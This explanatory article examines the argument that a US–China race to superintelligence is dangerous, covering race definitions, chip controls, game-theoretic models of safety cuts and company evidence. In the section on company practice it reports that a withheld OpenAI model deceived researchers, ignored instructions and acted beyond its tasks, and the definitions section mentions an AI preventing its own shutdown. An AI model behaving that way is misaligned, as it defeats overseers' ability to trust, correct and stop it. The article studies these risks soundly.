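# Why a US–China race for superintelligence is argued to be dangerous

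## What the race is and where the two countries stand

The US–China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, each with some backing from its government, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Both countries want better AI for economic growth, medicine and military strength. But many researchers, and by autumn 2026 some heads of AI companies, argue that one form of this competition, a race to be first to superintelligence, is dangerous in itself. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

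The argument begins with leaders in Washington and Beijing coming to believe that whoever gets superintelligence first could overpower everyone else. Each side then has a reason to hurry, and a stronger one the faster the other seems to move. Hurrying leaves less time for engineers to learn to control such systems and for laws, workplaces and armies to adjust to them. It also frightens the rival. Together, the argument goes, these effects raise the chance of AI that nobody can stop, or of a war that one side starts to avoid losing the race. People dispute every step, including the first, since the two countries may not be in such a race at all.

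### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and be able to pursue complex goals by itself over long periods. Superintelligence would be more capable still, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Once AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI (recursive self-improvement), each advance could speed up the next, and capability could rise very quickly (an intelligence explosion). Nobody knows whether this will happen, but if it does, it could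 turn a small lead in the race into a very large one.

Researchers who warn about superintelligence mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but since September 2026 the term has also had a different official meaning in the United States. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies are now supposed to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) reported that the order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, so an agency's page on "SI" may just be about a chatbot. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand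 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies had kept the old term.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned chatbot is a nuisance that its maker can switch off, but a misaligned superintelligence might anticipate being switched off and prevent it. The result would be loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Loss of control is one route to what this literature calls a catastrophe, which is mass death or a permanent loss of human control, up to extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set their threshold for catastrophe at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight.

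Two countries are in a "race", in the sense used here, only when each speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI if the wish to reach it before others is the main thing driving its decisions about frontier AI, the most capable AI of the day. A country with that motive avoids any rule that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. These measures seem worthwhile because each country hopes to gain, or fears its rival will gain, a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to overpower all others.

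### Three statements of the case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, December 2024), the earliest of the three main academic versions of the argument against racing, starts from the premises of those who favor it. In its reconstruction, the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, the gain in power would have to come as a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual one, and it would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

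Katzke and Futerman argue that accepting these premises makes racing look worse. A rival that can see such a project coming has strong reason to attack it before it is finished. A technology that can defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Whoever controls the technology could also override democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman treat these dangers as successive barriers that a country would have to clear to "win". They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument doesn't depend on it. The argument does depend on its premises, so it applies only to people who accept them. They acknowledge that it doesn't address the case for an American lead based on trade or general strength, which they described in late 2024 as still the dominant view in US politics.

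In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticized a broader case for racing, which they say rests on four beliefs: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage; national security depends on who controls it; and some rival is already racing or probably will. They argue that even if all four are true, racing is a bad bet, because it raises several separate catastrophic risks and solving alignment would remove only one of them. They then question the second and fourth beliefs. They conclude that racing serves nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, and that the situation need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what.

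In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung addressed the argument to scholars of international relations, who they think have studied AI built for particular tasks and neglected general AI. The "triple risk" in their title is the risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new, and they call any analysis that omits it "drastically incomplete". They want the United States to put safety work first, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that has not clearly begun. Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper, which cites Katzke and Futerman in support, so the three works are closer to one developing position than to three independent verdicts.

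### How far apart the two countries are

By public measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the strongest of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The gap varies by skill. In October, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures cover only released models, and leading laboratories hold stronger ones back.

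A short gap doesn't show that Chinese developers could reach superintelligence first, because following is easier than leading. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but disclosed little about the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach with its R1 model four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, think the release itself gave competitors much of the help they needed, since it proved that the idea worked and showed them what to aim for. They also describe a more direct method called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If China's progress depends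 partly on learning from American models, it would slow somewhat whenever American progress slowed. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, adds that recursive self-improvement did not look imminent in China in September 2026, though this is a columnist's judgment and he gives no measurements.

The US government has tried hardest to maintain the gap by restricting chips, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, that met the limits, but the Trump administration banned it in April 2025. By December 2025 the administration was letting Nvidia ship a better chip, the H200, under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved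 like a country in a race.

The controls also let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this by requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, the best open-weight model in the world, still depends in part on hardware that American officials can block it from using. If it loses such access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*.

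It is less clear how well the controls will work over the long run. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo pointed out that DeepSeek had built its advanced models despite them, and that the electronics company Huawei was working to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where the American lead was greatest, toward better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could do original work.

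### What each government says it is aiming at

American officials often use the word "race". In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Trump's order of January 2025 (reprinted by CustomsMobile) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan, published six months later, was titled *Winning the Race*. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with rules. When reporters asked Trump on September 13, 2026 whether AI should slow down or face tighter regulation, he answered that the United States was leading China, that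 he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins AI "wins".

Of these, only the commission named AGI as the goal. In the Action Plan, the goal is the largest "AI ecosystem", along with the power to set standards and the economic and military benefits that would follow. A government could pursue that kind of industrial leadership without any view on superintelligence. But Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson also quote, holds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Both men justify speed by fear of the rival and accept less safety in exchange, so they are endorsing a race in the strict sense, even if superintelligence is not the declared goal.

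Chinese officials describe their aims differently. The day after Trump's remarks, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI should develop openly and for the good of all, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper its governance. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for AI development to slow, but only as far as American firms could keep their lead over China. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported the exchange for the state-run *Global Times*, along with a Chinese industry analyst's remark that the United States would not constrain China's progress. Such statements show how Beijing wants to be seen, but they are weak evidence of what it is doing.

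Domestic policy is a better guide to China's priorities. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes the use of AI in industry, public services and daily life. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rapley describes a government occupied with the effects of AI at home. It has pressed employers to slow job losses, encouraged schools to teach the use of AI, and written a formal regulatory framework that it offers to trading partners as a model. None of this makes China willing to hold back. On September 23, the day before President Xi Jinping met Trump at the White House, Rapley wrote that, in China's view, the Americans are welcome to slow down if they fear one of their own systems will break free, but China does not intend to.

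### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Some analysts doubt that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments in a race to AGI would invest heavily in the most advanced systems, keep their scientists at home and guard their models. They instead saw comparatively little government investment in such systems, researchers moving between laboratories and countries, and many frontier models free to download. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still found nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people tied to the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is pursuing superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying behind this story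 comes from technology companies, which benefit when officials believe regulation would help China. Triolo writes that China's most advanced models come from civilian companies that have little or no connection to the military and work on civilian applications.

Yet those same companies have stated ambitions to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that the company's purpose was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such ambitions in a note citing an October 2025 NBC News report on the new Chinese talk of superintelligence. Some of the doubters' evidence has also weakened over time. Kimi's open weights still support their view, since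 a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to give away its best model. But they also took the absence of technology controls as a sign that there was no race, and controls have since tightened with the November rule, though it was the American side that tightened them.

Much of the disagreement over whether China is racing goes away once separate claims are distinguished. Leading Chinese companies want AGI, or say they do. The Chinese state wants to be strong in AI and to spread it through the economy. But nobody has shown publicly that the state is racing, in the sense of speeding up frontier development for fear that Americans will reach superintelligence first. The lack of public evidence is itself some evidence against such an effort, because a project on that scale would need chips, power and people in quantities that are hard to hide. It isn't conclusive, since a small secret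 program might leave few traces. Policy can also change quickly if the leadership changes its mind, perhaps in response to American racing. On present evidence, racing driven by fear is easier to document in Washington than in Beijing.

### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, object to calling the competition a race. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, but that race ended when someone stood on the Moon. They say countries developing military AI steadily accumulate dangerous capabilities without reaching a point at which anyone has won. A lead doesn't last either, because knowledge leaks through published papers, researchers who change jobs, distillation and theft, and a leader who speeds up may speed up the follower too. They concede that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, last for decades.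 But those depend on factories and on craft knowledge that is hard to write down, whereas advances in AI spread easily. So the only lasting way to "win" would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They argue that officials should say so openly if that is the plan.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but their argument suggests how the contest could count as a race. They agree that a race needs a goal, and remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, but a decisive advantage would be a goal. If some level of AI let its owner dominate every other state, that level would be the finish line, even if nobody could tell in advance where it lay. Whether the race metaphor fits therefore depends on whether such an advantage is possible, which depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement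 would give a lasting lead. They argue that returns in technology usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, so rivals would catch up as soon as their own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues, writing five months later, think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

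The safety argument applies whether or not the race has a finish line. If there is one, the country that hurries toward it might at least gain something from the risk it takes. If there isn't, officials and companies who believe in one will still skip the same safety precautions, but for a lead that lasts only a few months.

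## Why rivals in a race spend less on safety

Safety work takes engineers, computing power and time that a developer could otherwise use to make its AI more capable. A developer without rivals can weigh that lost progress against the danger and wait as long as it likes, but one with a rival close behind also has to consider that the rival may not wait. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this choice, and in most of them the competitors can end up with less safety than they would all have preferred. The models differ in how much less, and in whether fear of a big enough catastrophe would make the competitors stop.

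### When racing is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research institute RAND, presents a very simple model of the race. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less weight on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

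Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one in four. The countries can then expect these payoffs:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, though both would have got 6 by holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too (6 instead of 5), so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists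 call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the shared cost, c, rises above (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared cost, and equals 2 in this example.

Fear of catastrophe can therefore support restraint, but only while each country trusts the other to hold back. Once one country has accelerated, both incur c whatever the second does, so c no longer affects the second country's decision. It gains 2 by accelerating too, in both columns of the table. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence puts states in the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding shared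 existential risk to a game between states could make cooperation possible.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for how likely a catastrophe must be before a side does better to abstain from building superintelligence when its rival abstains. If W is the value of winning, D is the harm of a catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, a side that builds while the other abstains can expect (1 − q)W − qD. It does better to abstain as well when q is greater than W/(W + D). For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It is above 50 percent only for someone who thinks the good of victory would outweigh the harm of a catastrophe. A reader replied that leaders may well think so for selfish reasons, since superintelligence that came quickly could save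 them from dying of old age.

This rule doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival, because neither side can lose a race that both have called off. That harm matters only to a side that expects the other to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. By the essay's arithmetic, officials who care that much about a catastrophe would accept such a risk only if they had already stopped expecting the rival to hold back.

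### How the size of a lead sets the level of safety

The two-by-two game treats safety as all or nothing, while *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats it as a matter of degree. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

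A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The second team would then expect a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) if it let the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to choose a lower level to stay ahead. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to go just below 0.2 to win. It would then expect slightly less than the 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) it gets by staying behind, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4 and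 a 60 percent chance of disaster.

More generally, with a lead of Δ, the second team gives up when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the winner's safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1. A lead of 0.5 would have let the leader in this example take every precaution. With the original lead and an enmity of 1, its safety level would have been 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80 percent. Both teams, including the loser, would be better off if the leader were more careful. But the other team could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions, and that threat keeps the leader's safety level down even though the other team never builds anything.

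Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when capability runs from 0 to 2, so that skill can count for up to twice as much as skipped precautions:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
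| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

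More surprisingly, knowing about each other's skill can lead teams to cut safety more. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting its safety a little, and the cut adds needless risk if the team would have won anyway. Teams that know they are nearly equal in skill know that a small cut would decide the race. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public tests now rank each new model against its competitors, so the bottom row of the table probably describes today's companies better.

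However, the result about information depends on each team making a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get nearly the opposite result with two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger rises only slightly once capability is ahead, the firms race. If it rises a lot, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms pace themselves. Between these cases, either outcome can last. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before the other responds.

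In a race with a single round, learning that a rival is close only gives a firm a reason to cut corners on safety. If there are many rounds, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down in return. Real AI development goes on for years, which is more like a race with many rounds, so openness about capabilities probably helps more than the 2013 model suggests.

### When a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike

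Catastrophe stopped mattering in the RAND game once the rival had accelerated. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this observation into a theory of the whole race. In the model, first circulated in December 2025, two states decide whether to deploy AGI. The state that moves first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and the first mover takes a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a harm D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

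- for the state that moves first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the state that follows, −(1 − π)D

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the harm is 1,000, the prize is 100 and the cost of deploying is 9. The first mover expects 90 − 100 − 9, or −19, and the follower expects −100, because a catastrophe would harm both. Going first is therefore better than following by 81. If the harm doubles to 2,000, the payoffs fall to −119 and −200, but the difference is still 81. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state would rather go first than follow, even though it expects to lose by deploying. It runs from 10 to about 121 with the original numbers, and from 10 to about 232 when the harm doubles. Tan concludes that a greater catastrophe does not deter the race and only widens the range in which deploying is self-destructive. Nuclear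 deterrence works differently, because a state that does not launch its weapons can expect to survive.

The harm cancels out of a state's decision only if its rival is certain to deploy just as unsafely when the state waits. If the rival might also wait, and both states get 0 when neither deploys, then waiting has an expected payoff of −100 times the probability that the rival deploys. That is better than the first mover's −19 whenever the probability is below 19 percent. A larger catastrophe favors waiting more strongly. If the harm doubles, waiting is better at any probability below about 60 percent.

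The same happens if the rival would be more careful. If it kept working until the risk fell to 1 percent, the follower's expected loss would be 10, and letting the rival go first would be the better choice. Tan also examines the opposite belief, common among people who run AI companies, that the rival would be less careful. A state that thinks its rival's AGI would carry a 20 percent risk expects to lose 200 by following, so moving first looks better by 181. For such a state, a larger harm is a reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium", and it could affect any American official who trusts American laboratories more than Chinese ones.

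Tan defends the main assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That seems right for the last weeks of a race between two states that can neither observe nor stop each other, but it poorly describes a period in which each state has years to watch the other. Tan partly agrees, writing that reliable checks on a rival's progress would remove the reason to rush as long as neither side was close to AGI, but could set off a sprint near the end.

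Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar for companies. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. This might be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. The model leaves more room for restraint than Tan's, because if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

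### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to be first

Competitors in these models hurry for several reasons at once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much each reason contributes. Gan models three companies that take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the main scenario, companies that race get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximize their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

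Gan measures the pressure to hurry by asking how much danger an extra month of delay would have to remove before a company would accept it. The measure of danger is a hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Under the common rule, a month is worth taking if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percent, because the only cost is that profits arrive later. A racing company would want a reduction of 8.3 percent, made up as follows:

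| Source of pressure | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25 |
| Each company counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates | 0.50 |
| A head start improves the odds of winning the market | 7.5 |

By this count, the contest to be first accounts for nine-tenths of the pressure, even though being ahead doesn't guarantee the prize in the model. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, up from a third when all three are level.

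The 7.5 percent is a residual, however. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, calculates how impatient they must be to do that, and attributes to the contest whatever impatience the other two sources can't explain. The 7.5 percent would therefore include anything else that makes companies hurry, such as investor demands or fear of China. The 18 months and the 75 percent are also assumptions, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

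The contest's share of the catastrophe risk is less clear than its share of the pressure. Removing only the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if companies first start counting all the danger their own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that contributes only 39 percent of the reduction. These two estimates of the contest's share average 65 percent, or 44 percent if the scenario starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. No single figure can show how much of the risk comes from each source of pressure, because each makes the other worse.

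Two steps that companies could take by themselves would each leave the risk above 50 percent in the model. If one of the three companies slows down as far as the common rule would require, the others cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. If every company raises the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies race harder, which offsets part of the benefit, and the risk is still 54 percent. Gan applies the second result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but has no terms on speed, so in the model it would reduce the danger somewhat without slowing anyone down.

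### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people choose in a race, rather than assuming it as models do. They recruited volunteers online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it.

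Players who had chosen Unsafe could also lose everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each with the 10 percent maximum, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent. Players often chose Unsafe in all three groups, even though always choosing Safe would have earned both players more in the 60 and 90 percent groups than always choosing Unsafe.

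The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often with the 60 percent maximum as with the 90 percent one. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group after registering the plan.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

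The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han say these exploratory results are associations and don't show causation.

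The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group without competitors. It is also weak evidence about a danger that everyone shares. A player who held back in this game might lose the race but was safe from the opponent's accident, whereas a country that held back from building superintelligence would still be exposed to its rival's. Sharing the danger could make people more reckless, since caution no longer protects them, or less so, since they gain more from an agreement to hold back. A game in which players risk only their own accidents can't show which. It does suggest that people tend to match a rival's recklessness even when doing so is likely to leave them worse off. Officials may have the same tendency, but they also have advisers, intelligence reports and months to think, and the stakes are much higher than a bonus payment.

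### What the companies have done

Evidence from the companies is limited compared with the theory, and it is mixed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of later models had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, and the length of a test is an imperfect measure of its quality. But automated tests mostly check for known problems, and people can take weeks to find new ones.

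Tan also cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, after the team's two leaders resigned. Tan presents this as evidence that major laboratories are closing their safety teams, but it is a single case, and a company can move safety researchers to other teams without doing less safety work. It is more telling that, according to Tan, several researchers who left leading laboratories in 2024 said commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

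In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new AI model for safety reasons, the opposite of what the simplest theoretical models of a race predict. The company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It launched GPT-6 Astra early that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things beyond the tasks it had been given. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it had fallen short on safety. A successor, GPT-6.2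 Astra, came out in November.

A company in a close race can still turn down a release on safety grounds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can all increase it. The value of reliability may explain much of OpenAI's decision. An AI agent that lies to its users and opens applications without permission is a bad product, and OpenAI would have borne much of the damage through lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment.

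In the models, that is a private risk, which gives a company reason to be careful even when its rivals are not. Tan's first remedy for the suicide region is to create a private risk artificially, by making developers put up money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of how a company would handle dangers that would fall mostly on other people or wouldn't show up until after a release. The delay was also only about a month, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have made the same decision if the delay had been a year.

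### Commercial rivals and China

Nearly all of this evidence is about competition between companies. The *Financial Times* report attributed OpenAI's shorter testing to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. The companies in Gan's model race even though the model includes no foreign rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests why the closest competitor might matter most. When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and teams further back have no effect. The leading American companies are closer to one another in capability than to the best Chinese developer. By this logic, they would have almost as much reason to hurry if China stopped building frontier models.

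But the formula assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other. If hostility varies, each rival limits the leader's safety to the leader's lead over that rival divided by that rival's enmity, and the lowest limit applies. An American competitor that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25 would limit the leader's safety to 0.4, while a Chinese competitor that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would limit it to 0.3. The Chinese competitor would therefore determine the leader's safety, even though it is further behind. This is more likely if governments take charge of development, since a government probably minds a foreign victory more than a company minds losing customers to a competitor.

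For now, rivalry with China affects AI safety mainly through politics, as an argument against regulation. American companies compete with one another, which gives each a reason to shorten its testing. A rule requiring all of them to test for longer would remove most of that pressure, but rivalry with China gives the government a reason not to impose one.

A foreign rival close behind would also make such a rule less effective, because it would limit how long the rule could delay the companies. Gan tests a common rule that can delay them by at most 12 months. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 47 percent with that limit, and to 6 percent without it. If the United States were willing to slow down only until China caught up, and China is about three months behind, the limit would be much shorter than 12 months.

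## How racing speeds AI up and what the lost time was for

A three-month delay matters little if AI improves at a steady pace, but far more under recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI speeds up the research that produces the next. In 2026 the leading companies began handing large parts of that research to their own models, and some of their leaders started asking for more time.

### How AI could speed up its own development

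In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In the current version of the idea, AI first takes over some of AI researchers' tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and then takes over more as it improves. Software matters most at first, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while a better chip has to be manufactured first.

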